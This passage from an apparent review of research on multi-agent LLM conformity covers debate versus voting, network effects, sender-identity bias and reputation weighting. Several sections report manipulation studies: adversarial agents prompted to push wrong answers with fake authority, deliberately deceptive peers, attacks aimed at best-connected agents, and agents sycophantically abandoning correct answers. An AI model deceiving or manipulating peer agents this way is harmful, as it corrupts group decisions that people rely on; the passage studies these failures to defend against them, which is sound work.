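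Agents that weighed independent votes correctly would respond more strongly to the same percentage split in a larger group. If each peer is right 70% of the time, a 60–40 split among ten peers is a lead of two votes, which favors the majority's answer by 5.4 to 1. The same split among a hundred peers is a lead of twenty votes, which favors it by more than 20 million to 1. A weaker response in larger groups would be sensible if the agents suspected that peers had copied one another, but difficulty reading long lists is a simpler explanation.

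Unlike some studies, *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found no effect of group size on conformity, which stayed between 55% and 65% in groups of 10 to 40 GPT-4o-mini agents. But the prompt told dissenting agents to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so the rate partly measures obedience to that instruction.

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Tathagata Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) tested how each additional peer changes a model's belief. They told small models that from zero to ten out of ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. The probability that Qwen2.5-3B adopted the claim followed an S-shaped curve as endorsements increased, and Mistral-7B behaved similarly. Banerjee and Moghaddas treat this curve as characteristic of complex contagion, in which a belief needs support from several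 peers to spread.

Weighing independent evidence produces a curve of the same shape, because each vote adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. For the agent that is 90% sure of A, the curve would cross 50% between the second and third vote. So the shape alone can't show whether a model is weighing evidence or following a crowd. The effect of the instructions is more informative. Agents with a credulous persona adopted even implausible claims after one endorsement, and agents with a sceptical persona rejected plausible claims that all ten peers had accepted.

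### Which agents read which

In a large system, agents usually read messages from only some of the others. Banerjee and Moghaddas put 30 agents in clustered and random networks with the same average number of neighbours per agent. In the clustered networks, an agent's neighbours were often neighbours of one another. When claims were near the threshold for spreading, an average of 67% of agents ended up believing them in clustered networks, compared with 43% in random ones. Neighbours who influence one another give less independent support, so these claims spread further in the networks where agreement was weaker evidence.

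The researchers also added agents that never gave up a belief, waited for the belief to spread, and then removed those agents. The rest of the group kept believing it. Establishing a belief took more pressure than maintaining it, and the difference was largest for the least plausible claims.

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of seven agents on 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated between January and June 2025. The agents ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. In each round, every agent reported a verdict and its confidence, and a program set the agent's new verdict by combining its report with its neighbours' reports. A parameter, *α*, set the weight of the agent's own report relative to each neighbour's. At *α* = 0.75, an agent with six equally confident neighbours changed its verdict only if at least five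 of them disagreed.

| GPT-4o agents | Accuracy, 2 neighbours | Accuracy, 6 neighbours | Rounds to agree, 2 neighbours | Rounds to agree, 6 neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *α* = 0 (neighbours' reports only) | 70% | 74% | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| *α* = 0.75 | 79% | 85% | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| *α* = 1 (own report only) | 78% | 80% | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Agents with more neighbours agreed sooner and were somewhat more accurate on average. But when networks were dense and agents gave their own reports little weight, Han and colleagues also found more high-confidence errors, which they call "wrong-but-sure" cascades. The standard errors were as high as nine points, so the smaller differences in accuracy mean little. The results also reflect the formula as much as the models. Agents probably converged even at *α* = 1 because they still read their neighbours' reports before writing their own.

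In a star-shaped network, where six agents report to a central one that decides for the group, the central agent's ability mattered most. Accuracy was 77% with GPT-3.5 at the centre, even with GPT-4o agents on one side, and 82% with GPT-4o at the centre, even with GPT-3.5 agents on one side. Central agents are also attractive targets, since *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) concludes that attacking a group takes the least effort when the attacker targets its best-connected members. The agents in that experiment had to agree on a name for something, so it measured control over a convention, not accuracy.

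### Disagreements that collapse

A debate is most useful when the agents disagree and at least one is right. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) measured how often debates in such cases failed to bring every agent to the correct answer. They call this share the disagreement collapse rate, and it includes both debates that end in a shared error and debates that end with the agents still disagreeing.

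The researchers ran five-round debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In some debates, a judge, also Qwen3-32B, chose among the final answers. The results are for 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with the collapse rate in brackets. For a mixed group, the single-agent figure is the better model's.

| Agents | One agent | Debate | Debate with a judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% (62.7%) | 71.1% (45.8%) |
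| Two Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% (62.1%) | 65.6% (36.8%) |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 66.5% | 65.8% (55.3%) | 72.3% (41.6%) |
| Three Qwen | 66.5% | 72.1% (31.7%) | 72.8% (36.4%) |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5% | 73.0% (27.5%) | 74.2% (36.8%) |

If two agents disagree and one is right, choosing between their answers at random would give a collapse rate of 50%. All three pairs did worse than that without a judge, although some of their failures were unresolved disagreements. Groups of three did much better, but they often start with two correct agents, which makes the task easier. Their gain in accuracy over one agent could also come from counting three votes.

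To find out why debates collapsed, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score how much each agent echoed the others without reasoning for itself. On a set of common-sense questions, agents with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often (correlation 0.90). Both measures come from the same conversations, so the correlation does not prove that the tendency to echo others caused the errors.

The researchers then changed agreeableness directly, using eight prompts that told agents how to behave, from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony first. Across all combinations of prompts, two Qwen agents' accuracy on the common-sense questions ranged only from 82.0%, when both were peacemakers, to 83.9%, compared with 83.6% without any such prompt. Accuracy varied more for a Qwen agent and a Llama agent, from 79.0% to 82.1%, compared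 with 81.0% without a prompt.

Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, as many of their best groups did. The evidence for this is weak because the Qwen and Llama pair did best with two troublemakers, and picking the best of dozens of combinations after the fact exaggerates the gain. It seems safer to conclude only that groups should not be made up entirely of peacemakers.

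### Voting instead of debating

If agents' first answers are reasonably independent, a program can simply count them as votes. Several comparisons suggest that voting accounts for much of the gain people attribute to debate. In Du and colleagues' grade-school maths test, voting provided half of debate's gain over a single agent, but in their arithmetic test it provided little of the gain. In Batra and colleagues' tests, debate barely improved on voting.

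A simple model shows why debate might add so little. Suppose seven agents are each independently right 70% of the time, and they keep copying randomly chosen peers until they all agree. If five of them start out right, the group ends up right with probability 5/7. Averaged over many questions, the group is right 70% of the time, the same as one agent. A majority vote on their first answers would be right 87% of the time.

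If debating agents always adopt the majority's answer, the result is the same as a majority vote on their first answers, but takes more compute. Debate does better than the vote only if correct agents persuade others more often than their numbers alone would predict. They might have this advantage when, for example, a correct proof is easier to recognise than to find. Saving the agents' first answers before the debate takes almost no effort and lets a developer check whether correct agents had this advantage.

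### Where discussion improved the majority

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, found such an advantage in a far larger study. They simulated more than 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some groups discussed competition maths problems with two possible answers, and others political statements.

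Each agent in the maths groups saw a different example problem with a worked solution. In every round, it read short messages from its neighbours, some described in the prompt as colleagues it tended to agree with and others as colleagues it tended to disagree with. It gave a quick answer five times, and the researchers averaged them. The agent then wrote two sentences stating its answer and its strongest reason.

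In all four models, wrong majorities became correct more often than correct majorities became wrong. The improvement was strongest in Gemma, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. Because each group is compared with its own majority before discussion, this is evidence that discussion can improve on an initial vote.

To explain the improvement, El and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts an agent's next answer from its starting tendency and its neighbours' current answers. Among neighbours the agent tended to agree with, those with the correct answer had more influence. In GPT-4o-mini, the fitted weight was 3.22 for a correct neighbour and 2.91 for a wrong one. Across all four models, the weight was 11% to 17% higher for correct neighbours, so wrong neighbours had almost as much influence. A small advantage can still matter over eight rounds with many neighbours. However, the equation leaves out the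 content of the messages, and some of the apparent influence could come from agents already leaning toward the correct answer.

Agents also converged on questions that had no correct answer. On political statements, groups drifted to the right for three of the models, and the share of Gemma groups that leaned right rose from 75% to 96%. In the maths problems, Llama groups drifted toward one of the two answer labels, although each was correct equally often. Growing agreement is therefore not a sign that a group is approaching the truth, even in the experiment where discussion helped most clearly.

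The same equation predicted the answers of larger groups that combined GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On new maths questions, its predictions had a balanced accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. This measures how predictable the agents' answers were, not how often they were correct. Most evidence on whether majorities mislead agents still comes from older or smaller models.

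Differences in design could explain why discussion helped more here than in other studies, where the gains from debate were weak. El and colleagues kept only questions on which agents' answers varied a lot, so there were many errors to correct and the first vote was less informative. Their agents also had to answer on intuition, without working through the problem, so the first reasoning may have come in the messages. In Du and colleagues' debates, each agent wrote out a solution before the first vote, which left less for discussion to add.

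The effect of discussion could also depend on how many agents are correct at the start. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) describes a critical share of initially correct agents that separates groups that find the truth from groups that lose it. Discussion could therefore make the same agents, under the same rules, more accurate on one set of questions and less accurate on another.

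The agents in *Physics of Agents* may also have gained more from extra computation than from one another. El and colleagues note that language models often do better with more computation per question, citing multi-agent debate as an example, and suggest that a similar mechanism helps their groups. Having each agent write and reread its own reasons for eight rounds, with no messages from peers, would separate the two explanations.

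## Who is speaking

Unlike a simple vote, agents that read one another's messages may not give every peer the same weight, because the messages usually carry names. A name can change a message's influence even when the content is the same.

An agent's update is independent of sender identity if swapping the names on the messages, with their contents and order fixed, leaves the update unchanged. Write *c*ᵢ for the content of message *i*, *s*ᵢ for the name on it, and *B* for the agent's belief after reading all the messages. The condition is

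$$B\big((s_1,c_1),\dots,(s_n,c_n)\big)=B\big((s_{\pi(1)},c_1),\dots,(s_{\pi(n)},c_n)\big)$$

for every way *π* of reassigning the names. Suppose a peer called Doctor sends a proof and a peer called Assistant sends a guess. The agent should end with the same belief if Assistant sends the proof and Doctor sends the guess. In a debate, the agent also rereads its own earlier answer, so "you" counts as one of the names.

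A speaker's name may come with a track record, a claimed status, or membership in the reader's own model family. A record of correct answers to similar questions is good evidence of accuracy, if the record is true. A title such as "professor" may correlate with accuracy, but anyone can write it into a prompt. Membership in the reader's own family is not evidence of accuracy, and agreement within a family is weaker evidence if its models share mistakes.

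### Records and titles

Batra and colleagues tested track records and titles separately. They showed a small model its own argument for one answer and a peer's argument for another. A short note described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change in the note multiplied the odds of the peer's answer against the model's own.

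| Model | Professor instead of ordinary person | Strong record instead of poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.08 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.21 | 6.72 |

A peer's record mattered more than its title in all three models. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. That ordering is sensible, but the record was only a phrase in the prompt, with no past answers to support it, so a dishonest peer could claim a strong record as easily as a professorship.

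Models also respond to credentials that are irrelevant to the question, such as a safety audit when the question is about physics or the lengths of two lines. In their version of Asch's experiment, Soffer and colleagues described some of the scripted peers as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited". The conformity rate was 13.3% with unlabelled peers, 19.6% when the peers had a credential, and 6.2% when the prompt said they lacked one.

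The rate reached 35.8% in the worst case, when six peers with the credential gave the wrong answer, one peer without it gave the right answer, and the prompt told the model that it held the credential too. Without the correct peer, the rate was 23.5%.

### An agent's own answer and its peer's

*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives the most detailed model of how names affect updates, using the labels "you" and "other agent". It defines identity bias as an agent's tendency to weigh an answer differently because of whose it is. An agent can lean toward its peers, which the paper calls sycophancy, or toward itself, which it calls self-bias.

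Their model gives the agent a positive number *α*ₖ for each possible answer *k*, with a larger number representing a stronger belief. The agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these parameters, then draws its answer from those probabilities. Averaged over the first draw, the probability of answer *k* is *α*ₖ divided by the sum of all the numbers.

Now suppose the agent has answered *o* and its peer has answered *p*. After reading both answers, the agent adds a weight *w*(self) to its number for *o* and a weight *w*(peer) to its number for *p*. Conformity is the probability that the agent's next answer is *p*, and obstinacy is the probability that it repeats *o*. If *T* is the sum of all the numbers after the update, then

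$$\text{conformity}=\frac{\alpha_p+w_{\text{peer}}}{T},\qquad \text{obstinacy}=\frac{\alpha_o+w_{\text{self}}}{T},$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{conformity}-\text{obstinacy}=\frac{(\alpha_p-\alpha_o)+(w_{\text{peer}}-w_{\text{self}})}{T}.$$

The difference in *α* reflects what the agent believed before it read anything. The difference in *w* is the identity bias.

For example, suppose the agent's numbers are 6 for its own answer, 3 for its peer's and 1 for a third option. If it adds 1 for itself and 4 for its peer, the numbers become 7, 7 and 1. The unequal weights have cancelled out its initial two-to-one preference for its own answer, so it is equally likely to keep that answer or switch to its peer's. If it adds 2.5 for each instead, the numbers become 8.5, 5.5 and 1, so it keeps its answer 57% of the time and switches to its peer's 37% of the time.

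To remove the bias, Choi and colleagues hide who wrote each response. The usual debate prompt labels one response "your most recent opinion" and the rest as other agents' opinions. The anonymised prompt lists them all in random order as numbered opinions from agents. If the two weights are then equal, the identity term is zero. For identical copies of a model, the belief term also averages to zero, because either copy could have given either answer. Conformity should therefore equal obstinacy on average.

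Choi and colleagues prove what follows from equal weights, but they don't prove that hiding the labels makes the weights equal. They argue that it does because an agent without labels has no basis for treating the answers differently. This is plausible for copies of one model, but in a mixed group an agent might recognise its own style. Soffer and colleagues cite evidence that post-training teaches models to distinguish their own text from other models'.

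The experiments used five copies of each model, with each copy reading one peer's response. These are the results for 272 questions on professional medicine:

| Model | Conformity, names visible | Obstinacy, names visible | Conformity, names hidden | Obstinacy, names hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
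| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% |

Qwen2.5-32B sided with its peer four times as often as with itself when labels showed who had given each answer, and about equally often when the labels were hidden. Choi and colleagues measure this identity bias by subtracting obstinacy (keeping one's own answer) from conformity (adopting the peer's), then comparing the result with and without labels. Across five models and four sets of questions, labels shifted the balance towards the peer in 18 of 20 cases. Both exceptions came from Mistral-7B, which mostly repeated its own answers to grade-school maths problems. The bias was larger in a second round of debate. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was smaller when four peers disagreed with the agent than when one did.

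The hidden-name results are not always balanced, for example with Llama-3.1-8B. The two prompts also differ in more than the labels. The usual prompt always puts the agent's own answer first and then asks it to consider "these agents' opinions", which could favour the peer through position or wording.

A more controlled test by Batra and colleagues found the opposite bias. They swapped which response was labelled "your most recent opinion" and which was labelled as a peer's, without changing the wording of either, and tried both orders. Labelling a response as the model's own multiplied the odds that the model chose that response's answer by 2.1 in Qwen3.5-9B, 3.0 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 in Gemma-4-E4B. Moving the response to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the conflict. The direction of the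 bias seems to depend on the procedure, possibly because Batra and colleagues forced an answer before the model could write any reasoning, while Choi and colleagues let it reason first.

Equal weights are also not always the right target. An agent's earlier answer came from the belief it is now updating, so counting that answer again adds no evidence. An answer from a peer that has seen different information does add evidence, so it deserves more weight than a repetition of the agent's own. Part of what the measure counts as sycophancy could therefore be reasonable in a group whose members know different things, though it is harder to defend among identical copies that have read the same question.

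### What anonymity does to accuracy

When Choi and colleagues hid the names, agents gave up fewer correct answers to wrong peers, but they also accepted fewer corrections. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rate of harmful changes fell by 64.3% and the rate of beneficial ones by 14.9%, relative to the rates with names shown. These rates cover only cases in which one agent was right and its peer was wrong, so if such cases are rare, even a large change in the rates barely affects overall accuracy. Overall accuracy stayed about the same in the three models for which Choi and colleagues report it.

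Their model predicts this. As in the earlier example of agents that copy random peers, reading answers from identical agents can raise or lower an agent's belief in the correct answer in a single debate, but it doesn't change the agent's average accuracy. The proof holds for any pair of weights, equal or not. So when agents are identical, hiding names should make their individual updates depend less on labels but should not make the group more accurate.

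### Insiders and outsiders

Researchers can also test the effect of group membership by telling an agent which peers belong to its own group. Soffer and colleagues added a sentence about membership to the prompt and put a group label beside each of the seven peers' answers. They used three divisions: AI assistants versus humans, the model's own family versus GPT models, and an arbitrary split into Group Blue and Group Green. The table gives the conformity rate, which was 13.3% without labels.

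| Division | Seven wrong peers from the model's own group | Seven wrong peers from the other group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model families | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

On average, models followed their own group somewhat more than unlabelled peers, and followed the other group much less. People showed the same pattern more strongly in a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conforming 32% of the time without group labels, 58% with their own group and 8% with another group.

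The evidence that models favour their own family is weaker than the average suggests. The rise from 13.3% to 16.4% was not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers left out Llama-3.2-3B, an unusually conformist model, but they decided to exclude it after seeing the results. The drop for GPT peers was significant, but conformity fell even more when peers were in the other colour group, even though colour is unrelated to accuracy. Models may be reacting to being told that a peer is an outsider, whatever the basis for the division.

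Peers labelled as human were an exception, since models followed them only slightly less than unlabelled peers. The unlabelled peers were described as "participants" in a study, so models may have assumed they were human. Expertise may change how models rank humans and AIs. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) compared advice from friends, human experts and other language models, and concluded that models gave more weight to human experts than to other models.

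Group labels also changed the effect of a correct dissenter. Soffer and colleagues replaced one of the seven wrong peers with one who gave the right answer. In Asch's experiment, such a dissenter made people far less likely to conform.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's group | Correct ally from the other group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
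| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, a correct outsider made the model more likely to agree with the majority. This is a serious failure to judge messages independently of who sent them, because the correct message should have helped. The researchers do not establish why this happened. The outsider's label may have drawn attention to the others being insiders.

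Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects. Conformity to unlabelled peers fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and on average, neither group label significantly changed that lower rate. Developers who turn off reasoning to save money may therefore bring the bias back. The experiment shows that models respond to empty labels, but because all of the majorities were wrong, it doesn't measure how harmful this would be when some majorities are right.

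### Hiding names throughout a pipeline

In a working system, an agent can see model names in more than one place. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) examined TRUST, a system that scores political statements for factual argument, respect for others and emotional appeal. Three agents, called advocates, score each statement from a critical, a balanced and a charitable point of view. If their scores differ enough, they read one another's scores and reasons and may revise their own. Model names appear both in these exchanges and in notes from an earlier fact-checking agent.

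Dietrich measured how far each advocate moved toward the average of its peers' scores. For example, a balanced advocate running GPT-5.2 scored a statement about the minimum wage for factual argument on a scale from −2 to 2. It first gave the statement a 0, while its peers gave −1 and 0, and then lowered its score to −1. This counts as +1 because the advocate moved one point in its peers' direction. A move away from them counts as negative.

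The table shows how much more, on average, advocates moved toward their peers when names were visible than when they were hidden. A negative figure means that they moved more when names were hidden.

| Advocates | Names hidden only in the exchange | Names hidden everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three Claude | −0.009 | +0.030 |
| Three Gemini | −0.018 | +0.037 |
| Three GPT | +0.003 | +0.087 |
| One of each | +0.003 | −0.031 |

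Hiding names only in the exchange made almost no difference. When Dietrich also removed the fact-checker's name, the effect was positive for the three single-model groups and negative for the mixed group. Dietrich concludes that shared identity increases deference in single-model groups, while in mixed groups the fact-checker's name helps different models coordinate.

The data can't support that conclusion yet. There were 30 statements and five runs of each, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Dietrich also ran two identical tests with all names visible, one for each comparison. The mixed group's score differed by 0.037 between them, and the Gemini group's by 0.062. Both gaps are larger than the effects of hiding names everywhere in those groups, so the change of sign may be due to chance.

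The near-zero results may simply mean that names in the exchange had no measurable influence. Dietrich instead says that the two routes have opposite effects and cancel out, but the fact-checker's name was visible on both sides of that comparison, so it could not have offset the effect of names in the exchange. Advocates still moved toward their peers by 0.2 to 0.65 points on average, whether or not they could see who the peers were, so much of the influence in TRUST seems to come from the scores and reasons themselves. It is still sensible to check every route by which a name can reach an agent before calling a system anonymous.

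### Listeners differ more than speakers

If differences in influence came mainly from who was speaking, some models should persuade nearly everyone. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having seven open-weight models judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer common-sense questions and detect sarcasm. Two models labelled the same text independently. When they disagreed, one of them, the listener, saw the other's label and explanation and chose again. The researchers repeated each step ten times and scored influence from 0 (no change) to 1 (the listener always switched).

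Scores were above 0.5 for most pairs. They depended more on the listener than on the speaker. The standard deviation of models' average scores was 0.19 as listeners and 0.10 as speakers. Gemma 3 27B was the easiest to influence on every task, but it was also a persuasive speaker. GPT-OSS-20B was persuasive too, and it was the hardest to influence on the sarcasm task.

Across all models and tasks, listeners that gave more consistent answers tended to be easier to influence, with a rank correlation of 0.61. On the sarcasm task, Gemma 3 27B gave the same label all ten times for about 98% of texts, and its average score as a listener was 0.89. GPT-OSS-20B gave mixed labels for 58% of texts and scored only 0.28. A developer who picks the most self-consistent model to resist bad peers could therefore end up with one that is easily influenced.

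Model size was also a poor guide to influence. Small Gemma and Llama models influenced larger models from the same family at least as much as the larger ones influenced them, although small Qwen models had little effect on large ones. In 7% to 15% of cases on average, depending on the task, listeners moved away from the speaker's label and became more committed to their own. This effect was strongest in Qwen 2.5 72B.

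The same study tried to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of whose message it appeared to be. On the sarcasm task, Laustsen and colleagues showed each model its own label and explanation as a peer's, and the peer's as its own. After this swap, the influence of the message labelled as the peer's fell from 0.58 to 0.43 for Llama 3.3 70B and rose from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS's explanations therefore influenced both models more than Llama's did, which suggests that content mattered a lot. But if only content mattered, GPT-OSS-20B should nearly always have returned to its own explanation, which it had rarely abandoned before the swap. A score of 0.39 is well short of that, so ownership probably mattered too.

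These models are small or mid-sized and chose between two labels, so the largest commercial models may behave differently. In groups like these, hiding names would not remove the largest source of variation. A developer also has to test how easily each listener gives in to the others, using the combination of models that will be deployed.

### When a reputation is evidence

Reliable sources deserve more weight, and agents can learn which sources are reliable. Ignoring identity altogether by hiding names seems to discard that knowledge.

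Reliable sources deserve more weight. Suppose five peers answer a question with two options, and their errors are independent. One peer is right 90% of the time, and the other four are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote, which weights all five equally, is right 78.6% of the time, compared with 90% for the best peer alone. By Bayes' rule, the best peer's answer has a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1. The other four have a combined ratio of only about 5 to 1 even when they all agree, so the group should always follow the best peer.

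It is less clear whether agents can tell who is reliable. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer a question after reading two peers' answers and reasons. The models also saw the peers' answers to five earlier questions, which one peer always got right and the other always got wrong. The researchers then reversed the peers' roles without warning. A model that relied on the peers' records should have done much worse, but accuracy changed by no more than about five points. The models had mostly learned to judge the new messages and ignore the history.

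Zhou and colleagues then split the task in two. The model first reads only the history and writes a profile of each peer, including which one is most reliable. It then sees the new question, the peers' new answers and the profile, but not the original history. They tested this with one strong peer and three others, which were either much weaker models or agents that deliberately inserted errors. The table compares this two-step method with one that ignores history, on 90 MMLU-Pro exam questions where peers gave their reasons.

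| Model | Weak peers, no history | Weak peers, with profiles | Deceptive peers, no history | Deceptive peers, with profiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | 82.2% | 86.7% | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.6% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.6% | 86.7% | 87.8% | 98.9% |

Profiles helped every model when peers were deceptive. When peers were merely weak, the gains were small, on a test where each question is worth 1.1 points. Real peers are also harder to tell apart than those in the deceptive test, where the strong peer was always right and the others were always wrong. The history didn't mark past answers as right or wrong, so the model had to judge them itself, and it can't build a useful record where it is unable to do so.

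Other designs score peers more explicitly. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) gives a peer more influence if it was right in similar past debates, and *MiniRep* (2026) proposes another way to combine answers based on reputation.

Hiding agents' names loses useful information only if the names indicate which agents are more reliable. Choi and colleagues gave agents roles such as Doctor and Assistant for the medical questions and found that hiding the roles reduced conformity to both by a third. This lost nothing useful, because both roles scored about 80% on their own. When the roles were visible, agents followed the Assistant more often than the Doctor. Choi and colleagues did not test a group in which one peer is much better than the rest, where hiding that peer's identity could do as much harm as in the example of the five voters.

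Treating a checked record as part of a message's content can reconcile the two sides. An agent may then weigh a peer's new answer by its graded answers to similar questions, but not by a name, title or family label alone. Two messages with the same text and the same checked record should have the same effect, whoever sent them. This still satisfies the condition at the start of the section, because swapping the names on messages does not change the records attached to them. The agent does not need to see names, because the router between agents can keep the records and use signatures to confirm who sent each message. Its update rules can ignore everything else about the sender.

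The weight should depend on how long the record is. If a peer has answered *s* of *n* similar questions correctly and nothing else is known about it, a standard estimate of its accuracy is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

A peer that has answered five out of five questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 86%, so its next answer to a question with two options has a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1. A record of 95 out of 100 gives 94%, or 16 to 1, even though it includes mistakes. Short records can easily mislead. If one peer is right 70% of the time and another 60%, the weaker one will have the better score after five questions about a quarter of the time, and they will tie about as often.

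Equal weighting is therefore a reasonable default when peers are similar or their records are short. It lowers accuracy when peers differ a lot and the router has long, graded records on comparable questions. The grades have to come from outside the group, because if the router counts an answer as correct when most peers agree with it, peers that copy the majority will earn the best reputations. Rapport with the agent, which the KAIROS benchmark varies along with reliability, also can't replace graded answers.

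Even an accurate record of a peer's reliability covers only its past answers. When Zhou and colleagues made the trusted peer wrong and the distrusted peers right, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. A trusted peer can also become unreliable after a change of model, a move to an unfamiliar subject or an attack. Direct evidence, such as a proof the agent can check, should therefore be able to outweigh any peer's reputation.

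## How the message is worded

Even when names are hidden, peers' messages differ in more than their conclusions. One peer may write a cautious sentence while another writes three confident paragraphs. Messages differ in presentation, which covers confidence, length, fluency and any expertise the writer claims, and in content, which here means reasons the reader can check.

Write *e* for the checkable reasons in a message and *w* for its presentation. An agent's update is independent of wording if its belief after reading the message, *B*, satisfies

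$$B(e,w)=B(e,w')$$

for any two presentations *w* and *w*′ of the same reasons. In practice it is often hard to decide which parts of a message belong to *e* and which to *w*.

### A longer message can be a better one

Suppose an agent needs to know whether 2,491 is a prime number. A peer could send either of these messages:

- "2,491 is prime."
- "2,491 is prime. I divided it by every prime from 2 to 43, and there was always a remainder."

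The second message is longer and sounds more authoritative, but it also gives a reason that the agent can check with fourteen short divisions. Of the numbers from 44 to 2,500 that pass the same test, 353 are prime and only 2 are not. An agent that discounted the second sentence as padding would ignore strong evidence.

But 2,491 is one of the two exceptions, since it equals 47 × 53. The peer reported its divisions accurately, and the report makes a wrong answer more convincing. Distrusting long messages would protect the agent here only by luck. The agent could find the mistake by trying one more prime.

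Confidence is just as ambiguous. If a peer writes "I'm certain" with 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, the phrase triples the odds that its answer is right. If it writes the phrase every time, the phrase doesn't change the odds. An agent that sees a single message can't tell which kind of peer wrote it.

### One decision-maker and five peers

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of wording with those of numbers and ability. In the experiments, a representative agent reads a question and five peers' answers, each with a reason, and then decides. Some peers are adversaries, prompted to defend a particular wrong option as persuasively as they can. Some of these prompts explicitly permit fake authority or fictional sources. The other peers try to answer correctly.

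The researchers used MMLU-Pro exam questions, questions about software tools, and short stories from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one story, a witness to a fight outside a bar says a man threw a bottle at the bartender after being refused a drink, and the question is who started the fight. Other stories leave out the deciding fact, so the correct answer is "unknown".

The table shows the representative's accuracy with different numbers of GPT-4o adversaries. The stories in both story columns are about race or ethnicity and contain the answer.

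| Adversaries among the five peers | GPT-4o, science and maths exams | GPT-4o, stories | o4-mini, stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 53.8% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 79.2% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 59.7% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 51.6% | 71.7% |

The damage was small with one adversary and large with three. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, was more robust than GPT-4o on these stories. But on stories where the correct answer was "unknown", three adversaries cut o4-mini's accuracy to 66.8%, while GPT-4o still scored 88.2%.

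The instructions probably account for part of the drop. The representative had to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", and in some versions it had to synthesise its peers' input. An agent that reported its peers' majority view was arguably following these instructions. In a follow-up, when Ko and colleagues also asked for an explanation, Qwen2.5-14B answered that nobody could determine who started the bar fight, and cited the majority of the responses.

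The researchers varied the adversaries' ability by changing the model that wrote the misleading messages. The next table gives the representative's accuracy with three adversaries.

| Questions | 7B representative, 7B adversaries | 7B representative, 14B adversaries | 14B representative, 7B adversaries | 14B representative, 14B adversaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social bias | 75.0% | 69.7% | 78.9% | 69.4% |
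| Exams | 29.9% | 22.6% | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| Is a tool needed? | 46.4% | 28.0% | 39.0% | 8.8% |
| Which tool? | 69.5% | 61.4% | 66.0% | 58.7% |

All of these agents ran Qwen2.5, with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Replacing small adversaries with larger ones lowered the representative's score by 5 to 30 points. The largest drop came on a yes-or-no question, where any honest peer that answered wrongly gave the same answer as the adversaries.

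Ko and colleagues call this effect "perceived expertise". But the representative had no information about which model wrote each message, so it could respond only to the text. A larger model may write arguments that are both more plausible and more polished, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Length probably doesn't explain the effect, because the more capable adversaries typically wrote fewer than ten extra words.

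In several tests, Qwen2.5-14B adversaries misled Qwen representatives more than GPT-4o adversaries did. The researchers suggest that a message is more persuasive when its style resembles the reader's own. GPT-4o may also have defended falsehoods less strongly.

### Length and rhetorical style

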